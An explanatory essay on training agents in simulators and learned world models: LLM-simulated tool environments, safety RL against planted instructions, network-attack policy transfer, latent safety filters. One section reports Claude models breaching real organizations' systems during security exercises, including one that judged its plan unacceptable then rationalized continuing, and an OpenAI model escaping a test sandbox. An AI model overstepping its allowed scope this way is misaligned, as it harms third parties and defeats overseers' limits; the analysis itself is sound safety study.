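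Randomization is harder to specify for a language-model agent than for a car. Engineers can cover most roads by varying friction from 0.4 to 0.9, and they can vary a timeout rate in the same way, but no numerical range covers how much a stranger values their files. An agent could handle every timeout perfectly and still delete the only copy of someone's thesis.

### Environments that a language model imitates

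Writing a realistic copy of every tool takes a lot of work. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tools with another language model. This model is given descriptions of the tools, the history so far and one example of a completed task. Whenever the agent makes a tool call, the model writes a response that the software might have given. If the agent asks for a customer's details and there is no such record, the model makes up an address and a date of birth. At the end, it judges whether the agent succeeded and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

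Agents learn from environments imitated by a language model. On a customer-service benchmark, training on examples written by a language model raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 23.8 to 49.3. Reinforcement learning in the imitated environment then raised it to 51.0. In office tasks, the same kind of practice raised another small model's score from 42.6 to 49.6. These benchmarks measure whether the agent completes its tasks, but not any damage it does along the way.

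*CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant approach to training tool use. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used language models with as few as 8 billion parameters to invent the tasks, play the user, imitate the tools and grade the results.

An environment imitated by a language model is a borrowed world model, and one error can easily affect several parts of it. If the language model wrongly treats every deleted file as recoverable, its tasks, tool responses and grades could all reflect that mistake. Engineers could compare several language models, as SPiDR compares several simulators, but models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake.

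A language model used as a simulator can also leave out harm more easily than a physics engine can. A physics engine computes a collision between any two objects in the scene, even if nobody expected them to meet. A language model generates text saying that a deletion ruined somebody's work only if that is a likely continuation of the text so far.

### Training that counts harmful actions

Few studies train agents in simulated tools and then measure harmful actions. In two that give detailed results, the tools are ordinary code.

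In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones, and asking the user before doing anything sensitive. When an agent asked, the sandbox returned a random yes or no. Training on random answers can teach an agent to ask and to obey the answer, but not which actions a real person would approve.

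They considered danger from malicious users and from tools whose responses contain planted instructions. The table shows the scores of their larger agent, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Defence | Resisting risky requests (higher is safer) | Falling for planted instructions (lower is safer) | Correct tool calls (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 |
| Prompt guard, no safety training | 91.5 | 0.1 | 59.3 |
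| Training against malicious users | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 |
| Training against users and tools | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 |

Training against malicious users made the agent about four times as likely to follow planted instructions. Adding malicious tools to the training fixed this but undid most of the improvement in handling risky requests. So an agent can become safer against the hazards in its simulator but more vulnerable to one the simulator left out.

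The prompt guard had the best safety scores, but it scored only 4.3 on Sha and colleagues' own test of useful work, compared with 94.6 for the agent trained against both dangers. Their measure of resistance rewards not calling tools, so an agent that did nothing would score as very safe.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, built 82 practice environments with 805 tools, using GPT-5.1 to write the tasks and the starting conditions. Each attempt gets a score rᵢ from −1 to 1 for safe choice of tools, safe inputs to them, a safe final answer, and helpfulness. The main part of the reward is

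R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For sensitive requests, the weights are 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5 in that order. An agent that scores −1 on choice of tools and 1 on everything else receives a reward of (−2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5)/8.5, or about 0.41. An agent that is completely safe but scores −1 on helpfulness receives the same reward, so training with these weights does not favor it over the unsafe but helpful agent. A separate cost limit, as in a CMDP, would prevent helpfulness from offsetting unsafe behavior.

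The method still worked fairly well. Across four safety benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average risk score fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score for correct tool calls fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. When given an ambiguous request to clear unnecessary files, the trained agent asked for confirmation, while most of the alternatives deleted files. GLM-4.7-Flash's risk score fell much less, from 37.1% to 28.2%.

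Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation. When Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to copy examples of safe behaviour, its failure rate against planted instructions rose from 5.5% to 21.9%. With reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 0.1%.

These were in effect sim-to-sim tests. Loye and colleagues say that their method still needs to be tested with live tools and real users' instructions. Although the code for their practice tools was new, many of the tools' names came from two of the test benchmarks, so the tests may have been more familiar to the agents than a real office would be.

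*ToolHazard* (2026) gives language models a larger role, using them to build the environments, play the user and plan attacks on the agent. Li and colleagues trained an agent entirely against tools that a language model imitated live, but nobody seems to have counted the harmful actions of an agent trained this way.

Most of this research covers agents whose tools have clear names and inputs, according to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). A program can easily check whether an agent called a tool named "delete". An agent that works with a mouse and keyboard is harder to check, because the same click can open a file or erase it.

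### Moving between network simulators

Security teams use automated attackers to look for weaknesses in their own networks. Some of these attackers are reinforcement-learning policies, not language models, and they train in simulated networks because practising on a live one is unsafe. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, October 2026) tested whether such a policy still works in a simulator that other people built.

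Unlike driving simulators, which share units such as the metre, two network simulators may not even have the same list of states and actions. Saika and colleagues therefore wrote rules that translate both into common stages of an attack. They also trained an *encoder*, a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators hard to tell apart. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in the training simulator, CyberWheel, and in NetSecGame without further training of the policy.

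| Setup | CyberWheel | NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation rules and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Success in the training simulator did not predict success elsewhere well. The policy that won 99.1% of its attacks in training did only slightly better in NetSecGame than the one that won 60.5%.

In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, none of the policy's attacks succeeded with the rules alone, and all 20 succeeded with the encoder. The paper's abstract attributes perfect transfer to close alignment between environments, but its results describe this pair as having a large gap. With only two pairs of simulators, it is hard to say what makes transfer succeed.

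The encoder needs observations from both the training simulator and the target, and Saika and colleagues collected them by taking random actions. On a live network, these would be random attack actions, which training in simulation was supposed to avoid. They leave full tests on emulated networks, which run real software on virtual machines, to future work. Their figures measure successful attacks, not whether a policy would stay away from machines it had no permission to touch.

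### When the simulation is not sealed

The claim that training in simulation harms nobody depends on the agent's actions staying inside the simulation. This is a safe assumption for the braking car, because a steering command in a physics engine only changes numbers. But an agent in a practice network runs real commands on a real computer, and the network's configuration may be the only thing that keeps those commands from affecting anyone else.

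On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that this separation had failed. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security exercises. The models' task was to break into fictional systems and find a hidden piece of information.

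According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that helped run the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model's action affected 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had not targeted.

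At a rate of six runs in 141,006, a million training runs would include about 43 breaches. The rate comes from one particular mistake, so it is not a forecast, but training can involve enough runs for even a rare leak to matter.

Better configuration would have prevented these incidents, but it may not be enough for more capable agents, because an agent that is good at finding software flaws can also find them in the software that contains it. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

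### An agent that misjudges where it is

A robot's policy should usually do the same thing in the simulator and in the world, so a more realistic simulator makes it safer. But in a security exercise, the agent should break into only the practice machines, and realism makes it harder for the agent to notice that it has left the exercise. Anthropic points out that exercises often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real.

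Suppose an agent has learned that harm in a simulation doesn't count. If an action gains it 1 point and does 100 points of harm when the target is real, the action looks worthwhile whenever the agent is more than 99% sure that it is in a simulation. Telling the agent in its instructions that it is in a simulation might make it that sure. Simulator training wouldn't correct this belief, because every environment the agent sees there really is a simulation.

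The three models in Anthropic's incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026, and carried on.
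- **An internal research model** concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5's mistake is especially relevant to agents that predict before they act. The model correctly predicted what its action would do in the real world, but that didn't help because it was wrong about which world it was in.

The incidents happened in tests, not training, so they don't show that practice in simulators caused these mistakes. Anthropic also warns that they were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison of the models. It was arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluation organization, when it published this account.

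Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly listed which systems were part of the exercise. An agent can follow such a list without deciding whether its surroundings are real, and training could penalize actions against any machine not on the list, even a simulated one. But the agent still has to recognize which machine it has reached. In the most serious of the three incidents, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website.

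## World models that the agent carries

Claude Mythos 5 could predict what its action would do on the real internet, although nobody had built it as a world model. Engineers can also give a robot this ability deliberately, by training a neural network to predict the results of the robot's actions and keeping that network on board when the robot starts work.

Training adjusts the network until its predictions closely match what happened next in recordings of earlier steps. For a robot with a camera, predicting every pixel would be wasteful, so an *encoder* first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*. The model then predicts the next latent state, and other networks estimate the reward and cost from it.

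In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built two agents around such a model and compared them. One practises inside the model, and the other uses it to plan each action.

### Practising in imagination

SafeDreamer trains its policy on *imagined rollouts*, in which the policy starts from a recorded situation and acts for 15 steps inside the world model. SafeDreamer adds up the predicted rewards and costs, then adjusts the policy using a multiplier on cost, much as it would with rollouts from a physics engine.

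This agent's policy chooses actions directly, without predicting and comparing the results of different actions. It still uses the model's encoder and memory, which supply the latent state. If the agent also stops learning at release, the model protects it in much the same way as a borrowed simulator would. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains this kind of driving policy from a fixed set of recordings, using a model that predicts future scenes and estimates their safety.

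Huang and colleagues tested imagined practice on five simulated tasks in which a robot navigates by camera. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a world model, and incurred 94.3% less cost, the penalty for unsafe behavior. On two racing tasks, they also compared it with DreamerV3, which uses a similar model but ignores cost.

| Task | DreamerV3 reward | SafeDreamer reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer cost |
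|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, with a cost for skidding | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| Formula One, with a cost for hitting barriers | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

Avoiding skids cost the agent almost no reward, while avoiding barriers cost it about a fifth.

### Planning each action

SafeDreamer's planning agent repeats the following procedure every time it acts:

1. Draw 500 random sequences of 15 actions.
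2. Use the model to predict each sequence's reward and cost.
3. Select the sequences with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit. If too few meet it, select those with the lowest cost.
4. Draw new sequences similar to the selected ones, and repeat for six rounds in total.
5. Carry out the first action of a sequence from the final round, then plan again.

This takes 45,000 predicted steps per action.

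The cost limit was 2 for an episode of 1,000 steps, which scales down to 0.03 for a 15-step plan, so a single predicted collision rules out a sequence. Huang and colleagues didn't set the limit to zero because the model can predict a tiny cost even in a completely safe state, and then no sequence would pass.

Planning earned more reward than imagined practice in a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because the agent could predict their movements. Imagined practice did better when the robot had to push a box. The best technique was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, and the planner had difficulty finding that technique in a short search.

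Even a planner with a perfect model can be unsafe. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the actual simulator as its model, looked 15 steps ahead and did not estimate costs beyond that. It struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, possibly in part because it considered only 150 action sequences at a time.

The braking car shows how this can happen. Suppose it plans one second ahead, knows that the road's friction is 0.8, and is driving at 17.7 m/s. It doesn't predict a collision until the obstacle is 17.7 m away, but it needs 20 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, even though all its predictions were correct.

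Predicting further ahead would help, but errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, the chance of at least one is 14% over 15 steps and 63% over 100. SafeDreamer keeps its predictions short and can add a *cost critic*, a learned estimate of the cost after the last predicted step. In a crowded task, the critic made the planner more cautious. But the critic can also be wrong, especially about situations missing from its training data.

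### Where the unsafe data come from

SafeDreamer first collects data with a policy that acts at random, and the agent learns what a collision looks like by having collisions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training each task separately incurs substantial costs. All their experiments took place in simulation, where the collisions did no harm. Training a real robot this way would cause the harmful collisions that simulators were supposed to prevent.

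*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this by starting from policies already known to be safe, which could come from a simulator or human demonstrations. The agent then learns a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and explores in two stages.

In the first stage, the agent considers only policies that meet the cost limit under every plausible version of the dynamics. It runs the one whose predicted path is most uncertain. The new data rule out some versions of the dynamics, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops seeking uncertainty and maximizes reward, still within the limit.

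With high probability, the expected cost provably stays within the limit in every episode if the dynamics are smooth, the random noise is of a particular kind and the starting policy is safe. The number of episodes that guarantees a nearly optimal policy grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

On two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning, whereas a version that ignored uncertainty incurred some.

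For tasks with cameras, the researchers replaced the exact method with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each learn their own model, and added a penalty where the networks' predictions differ. SPiDR does almost the same thing with randomized simulators.

An untrained network can't predict danger, so the camera experiments began with 200,000 steps in which safety didn't count. These were 4% of the 5 million training steps, but collecting them would take a robot 67 minutes at 50 decisions per second. The researchers suggest that a real robot could collect this data under supervision. After this stage, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less than the other methods but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

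In tests by As and colleagues, SafeDreamer's imagined-practice agent did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on safety and reward. Huang and colleagues had found it far safer than LAMBDA. The two groups set different cost limits, 25 and 2, and As and colleagues focused on safety during learning rather than in the finished policy. The disagreement makes it hard to rank the methods from either set of results.

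### A limit for every sampled model

In theory, ActSafe checks each policy against the worst plausible dynamics. Finding that worst case is usually too difficult, so its practical version uses an approximate penalty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, instead samples a finite number of possible dynamics and requires the policy to be safe under each one.

It draws them from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. A Gaussian process can also generate complete functions at random, each of which is one way the world might work. The method proceeds as follows:

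1. Start with a rough model of the system and a bound, B, on how wrong it could be. Draw M possible dynamics.
2. Adjust each sample wherever it falls outside the range that the recorded data allow.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward that has a cost of at most d − Δ under every sample, where Δ is a safety margin.
4. Run the policy on the real system for one episode, add the recording to the data, and return to step 2.

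The policy in step 3 must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough. When no safe policy can do so, exploration ends and the agent uses the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose the braking car has only braked gently, and its five samples have frictions of 0.45, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. It must be able to stop within 20 m under all of them, so its maximum safe speed is 13.3 m/s. The uncertainty requirement then makes it brake hard on an empty road, which shows that the friction is between 0.68 and 0.72. The program moves every sample into that range, and the maximum safe speed rises to 16.3 m/s.

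Domain randomization draws friction values from a range that an engineer chose, and that range stays the same however much the car drives after release. Here, the sampled values reflect the uncertainty that remains given the data, so they change as the car learns. The cost limit also applies to each sample separately, not to their average.

The samples can still share an error, because none of them can account for something the car doesn't measure, such as tyre temperature. Engineers also have to choose the rough model and B. The paper suggests that the rough model could come from a simulator, with B covering its sim-to-real gap. If B is too small, the method may exclude the real dynamics.

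### What the guarantee requires

The safety proof needs just one sample that is close to the real dynamics. Suppose its predictions are within ζ of the truth for each of the D numbers that describe the state. The real system also has random noise with standard deviation σ. By a version of the simulation lemma, the real and sampled costs then differ by at most

Δ = T² c_max ζ√D / σ,

where T is the number of steps in the episode. More noise lowers this limit because it makes the real and sampled next states harder to tell apart.

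The policy's cost is at most d − Δ under every sample, including the close one, so its real cost is at most d even though nobody knows which sample is close.

The T² factor makes this hard to satisfy. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, c_max is 1, and the state consists of four distances with 1 cm of noise. For Δ to be 1, one sample must match the real dynamics to within half a micrometre. With 1,000 steps, the match must be 100 times closer.

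Such a close match is very unlikely in a random draw. The paper gives a lower bound on its probability,

exp(−D(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where φ(ζ) grows as the required match gets closer. If D is 4 and B is 3, the first term alone reduces this to about 1 in 66 million. Guaranteeing a close sample with 95% confidence would then take about 200 million draws, before counting φ(ζ).

The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five models with neural networks. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes its bound as a conservative worst case and reports that far fewer samples are enough in practice. That may be true, but then the evidence for safety in these experiments comes from their results rather than the theorem.

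The proof also assumes that the agent starts with a policy that is safe under every dynamics the rough model and B allow. The method finds a policy that is nearly optimal only among those it can reach through gradual, safe changes. A car that starts by passing an obstacle on the left might never discover a faster route on the right, because every route in between goes through the obstacle.

### Results on a race car

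The researchers tested the neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but slow policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. They trained the models on these recordings, then let the car learn for 75 episodes. They repeated the experiment three times.

The car earned more reward than the original policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. A version that checked only the average prediction of the five models had higher costs. Cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed minor contact with the tyres, so the car could count as "safe" even if it touched them. Three repetitions are also too few to learn much about rare accidents.

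This car carried its model in a limited sense. It used the model between episodes to improve its policy, but the policy chose each action without using the model. If learning stopped, the final policy would be as model-free as one trained in a simulator.

In simulation, the method stayed within its cost limits in every episode of five tasks, each run 25 times. The starting data came from a potentially unsafe policy. A similar method without extra caution exceeded the limit in some tasks.

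### Vetoing unsafe actions

A carried model can also check actions from another source, such as a model-free policy or a person with a remote control. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a *latent safety filter* that does this for hazards that are hard to describe with equations, such as a spill. The filter works with latent states, which each contained 544 numbers in one experiment.

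A classifier first learns a score ℓ(z), which is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. The program then computes a safety value by imagining what could happen next:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. The minimum keeps the worst moment on the path, and the maximum assumes that the robot does its best to avoid it. A negative value therefore means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does.

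When a policy proposes an action, the model predicts z′. If V(z′) is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value.

The filter works only if the model can recognize failures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which it never enters in the model's training data. When the model simulated driving into that area, the car "teleported" to a safe place in its prediction.

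The formula for V makes such errors more dangerous because it takes a maximum over actions, which selects the action with the safest predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that one of ten actions leads to an escape, the filter treats the situation as safe.

Learning agents can find these errors on their own. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of a video game. The agent found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, but these movements did not work in the real game. It did well in the copy by exploiting a mistake in its model, like the robots that learned to slide along walls in Habitat.

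### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

H measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts that a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, both terms are equal and u is zero, because the networks all make the same prediction. If half the networks predict heads with certainty and the other half predict tails with certainty, the first term stays the same but the second is zero, so u is large. SPiDR's variance penalty would not distinguish these two cases.

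The filter has to measure uncertainty about the step from one state to the next, not just about the predicted state. In the teleporting example, the imagined destination looked normal, and only the jump to it was strange.

UNISafe counts a step as a failure if u is above a threshold, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses recordings held back from training to ensure that most of the familiar steps pass. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter catches unfamiliar steps, because there are no examples of those to test it on.

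Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one task, a person controlled the arm remotely to play Jenga, where players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. A tower can fall in many more ways than any set of recordings will show. They report that the filter reliably proposed safe, familiar actions, even when the training data covered few of the possible failures.

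The networks in an ensemble can still agree on a wrong prediction because they learn from the same data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates may miss the errors that matter for safety. Its safety filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. If recent predictions have been poor, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them.

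This can catch an error that every network shares, but only after it has affected the robot. If the braking car's model is based on a dry road and the road is wet, the error is easy to detect within a tenth of a second of braking. But at 17.7 m/s with an obstacle 20 m ahead, the car still crashes. If it had first braked on an empty stretch, it could have slowed down in time.

The encoder can also remove information the filter needs. If it compresses wet and dry roads into the same latent state, the filter has to make the same decision for both. Allowing 17.7 m/s would let the car crash in the rain, while forbidding it would make the car drive too slowly on dry roads. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies how much unnecessary caution this causes.

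It compares three ways of teaching a filter about safety. Engineers can train a classifier on the latent states of a finished world model, include safety labels when they train the world model, or train a separate encoder on safety labels alone. The first method can use only the information the world model happened to keep. The other two can preserve details such as a wet surface, but only if someone has labelled examples in which those details determined what was safe.

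## Whether a training simulator protects as well as a carried model

Carrying a world model has a price. A planner like SafeDreamer's computes thousands of predicted steps before each action, and a latent safety filter can block safe actions along with dangerous ones. If training in a simulator protected people just as well, engineers could avoid all this. The argument that it does has four premises:

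1. A simulator can contain the dangers that matter.
2. Training in it produces a policy that avoids them there.
3. The policy still avoids them in the real world.
4. Once the agent is at work, it never needs to make a fresh prediction.

If all four are true, a carried model only repeats calculations that training has already done.

A simulator can leave out dangers that matter, such as the glass door that Sadeghi and Levine's drone hit. But a carried model is no better at learning about a danger that nobody wrote down or recorded. A simulator can repeat the same skid a million times, while a model that learns from real recordings needs those recordings to include a skid. Simulators are therefore better for teaching agents about rare accidents that engineers can foresee. A carried model does better with surprises that start mildly, such as tyres that slip a little before they slip badly.

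Training doesn't always produce a policy that avoids the simulated dangers. The quadrotor policy that flew between virtual cylinders exceeded its safety limit even in its own training simulator. Engineers can at least find such failures easily by running the policy many more times in simulation. A planner that uses a carried model can also fail to find a safe action in time.

Transfer to the real world fails when the simulator is wrong, and carrying a model doesn't automatically fix this. A braking car that carried an uncorrected copy of its simulator would crash on a wet road just like the model-free car. The advantage of carrying a model is that the agent can correct it. For a model-free agent, engineers have to allow for the simulator's errors during training, as SPiDR does, or look for their effects in recordings before release, as Dejavu does.

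When the task changes, the car needs a fresh prediction. Suppose it has to carry a patient who can't tolerate braking harder than 0.25 g. A car that carries the stopping formula can calculate that it should drive at no more than 9.9 m/s. The model-free car has stored only a speed of 17.7 m/s, so it needs more training. Engineers could have made the braking limit an input to the policy and trained the policy on many values, but only if they had expected such a request.

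### Two cars with the same exact model

Suppose two cars train in a perfectly accurate simulator. One borrows the simulator only for training, while the other carries a copy after deployment and can run it before every action.

If the borrowing car's policy is optimal, meaning that no policy within the cost limit earns more reward, the carrying car gains nothing from its model. Planning with a model is also a way of choosing actions from observations, so it counts as a policy and can't beat the best one. The borrowing car also reacts faster. An exact model doesn't correct a carelessly set cost limit, since both cars would have as many collisions as the limit allows.

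The result is different if the policy is not optimal. Suppose the simulator includes hills, but steep ones were rare in training. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.1 g of braking, so the highest safe speed falls from 17.7 to 16.6 m/s. The borrowing car can see the slope but had too little practice to learn to slow down for it, so it still drives at 17.7 m/s and needs almost 23 m to stop. The carrying car simulates the stop, finds that it would hit an obstacle 20 m away, and slows down.

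Neural networks rarely learn an exactly optimal policy, so a real car that carries a model would usually have something to gain from it. But an exact model doesn't make up for a poor search, as with Huang and colleagues' short-sighted planner. A safer design would follow the trained policy by default and depart from it only when the policy's whole manoeuvre ends in a collision in simulation and an alternative does not.

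### When the road changes

Suppose the friction varies from road to road and the car has a sensor that detects slight tyre slip. It needs the sensor because, in the simple braking model, gentle braking alone provides no information about friction. With the sensor, the car can estimate the friction from a light touch of the brakes, then use its onboard stopping formula to choose 14.0 m/s at a friction of 0.5 and 8.9 m/s at 0.2. A fixed policy that learned to drive at 17.7 m/s can't adjust its speed this way, and at a friction of 0.2 it needs 80 m to stop.

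But the measuring car also fails if ice begins after the measurement. Suppose it measures a friction of 0.5, drives at 14.0 m/s and reaches ice with a friction of 0.2 just as an obstacle appears 20 m ahead. It needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10.8 m/s. Even if it detects the ice immediately, it needs 2.6 seconds and 30 m to slow from 14.0 to 8.9 m/s, and until then it can't stop for an obstacle at the edge of its view.

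A fixed policy would be safe here if it were slow enough. A car trained under a worst-case limit with frictions from 0.2 to 0.9 always drives at 8.9 m/s and can stop wherever the ice begins, but that is half the safe speed at a friction of 0.8. If ice could begin anywhere, the measuring car would also have to drive at 8.9 m/s.

Measuring mainly lets the car drive faster on good roads. It also improves safety when the road is more slippery than the engineers allowed for in training, if the car finds out early enough.

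### Policies that infer the physics

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term *world model* for predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and recent systems blur the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and choosing actions. A policy with a memory also blurs the boundary between borrowed and carried models.

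If the braking car has a slip sensor and stores its recent readings, ordinary model-free training on frictions from 0.2 to 0.9 can teach it to choose the same speeds as the car with the formula. The fixed policy needed a sensor and a memory to handle the changing road, but not necessarily a world model.

Roboticists have trained such policies for years. Chen and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2018 work on a robot hand, whose policy had a memory and trained entirely in simulation with randomized friction and object appearance. In 2019, OpenAI ran a cube-solving hand in simulation and wiped its policy's memory partway through the runs. The hand slowed down, then recovered as the policy gathered new experience.

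*Rapid Motor Adaptation*, by Ashish Kumar and colleagues, made this inference a separate component in 2021. During simulated training, their walking policy received a short summary of properties such as mass and friction. A real robot can't measure these directly, so a second network learned to estimate the summary from the robot's recent movements. Both networks then ran on a real four-legged robot without further training.

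A policy of this kind can cope with some causes that its simulators left out. Overheated tyres slip much as tyres on a wet road do, so the braking car would slow down without any concept of tyre temperature. But this works only if the effect resembles something in training. At a friction of 0.1, the formula gives a safe speed of 6.3 m/s, while a policy that never trained below 0.2 might choose almost anything. The memory alone also can't predict the results of actions the car isn't considering, because that requires a model of braking as well as an estimate of friction.

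### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Perhaps a sufficiently capable policy must contain a complete world model, even if no one built one in. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition behind an early version of this claim, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved. If an agent can keep control of an outcome despite many kinds of disturbance, it must have learned what causes that outcome, what causes those causes, and so on. Domain randomization also trains policies under many disturbances, but only those that engineers chose to include.

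*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for agents that can pursue many goals. A goal here is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

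Let P be the real probability that an action in one state leads to another. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always has the best possible chance of success, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001.

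The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a car is to skid when it brakes hard on a certain road. The tester gives the car the goal of braking there 100 times and skidding either at most k times or more than k times. The car's first action must indicate which option it has chosen, and a competent car chooses the more likely one. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, the probability of a skid is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete world model.

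They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extracted models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem assumes that:

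- the agent observes the full state of the world;
- it can get from any state to any other;
- the transition probabilities never change;
- its choices are not random;
- it accepts the tester's goals and does well on them.

These assumptions exclude much of what matters for safety. An agent can't return from a fatal crash, and a road that freezes overnight changes the transition probabilities. The braking car has only one task, so a tester can't offer it a choice of goals.

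*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the proofs to agents that act randomly and agents that can't see the full state. But the goals still refer to the real state, even if the agent can't tell whether it has achieved them. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the real probabilities. For example, if every state looks the same, those probabilities don't affect which policies are optimal.

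### How much of the world a policy has to contain

The theorem is weakest for rare events, which include many serious accidents. Suppose the probability of a skid is 1 in 1,000. In 100 attempts, the car will most likely not skid, so a competent car makes the same choices as one that cannot skid. With these goals, a tester could tell the two cars apart only after raising the number of attempts to 693, when at least one skid becomes more likely than none. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that has limited goals or sometimes fails may never have to learn about improbable transitions.

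They also prove that nothing can be extracted from an agent that is competent only at goals for the very next step. Most simulator-trained policies look further ahead than that, but for a single reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such a policy reveals about its world. For n states and m actions, a policy that has no memory, doesn't act randomly and is optimal for one reward carries exactly

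n log₂ m bits

of information about its environment. Here n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal.

The proof counts the mⁿ policies that choose one of m actions in each of n states. For any reward that isn't the same everywhere, each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible worlds, so learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ. The proof assumes that every possible world was equally likely to begin with, although the result also holds for some other starting assumptions.

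In a world as large as Dyna-Q's maze, with 47 states and four actions, listing the best action for every state takes 94 bits, about as much as 12 letters of plain text. Describing all the transition probabilities takes 8,648 separate numbers. By this measure, the car trained in a borrowed simulator keeps very little of it. A neural network may store much more than the best actions, but training on a single task doesn't require it to.

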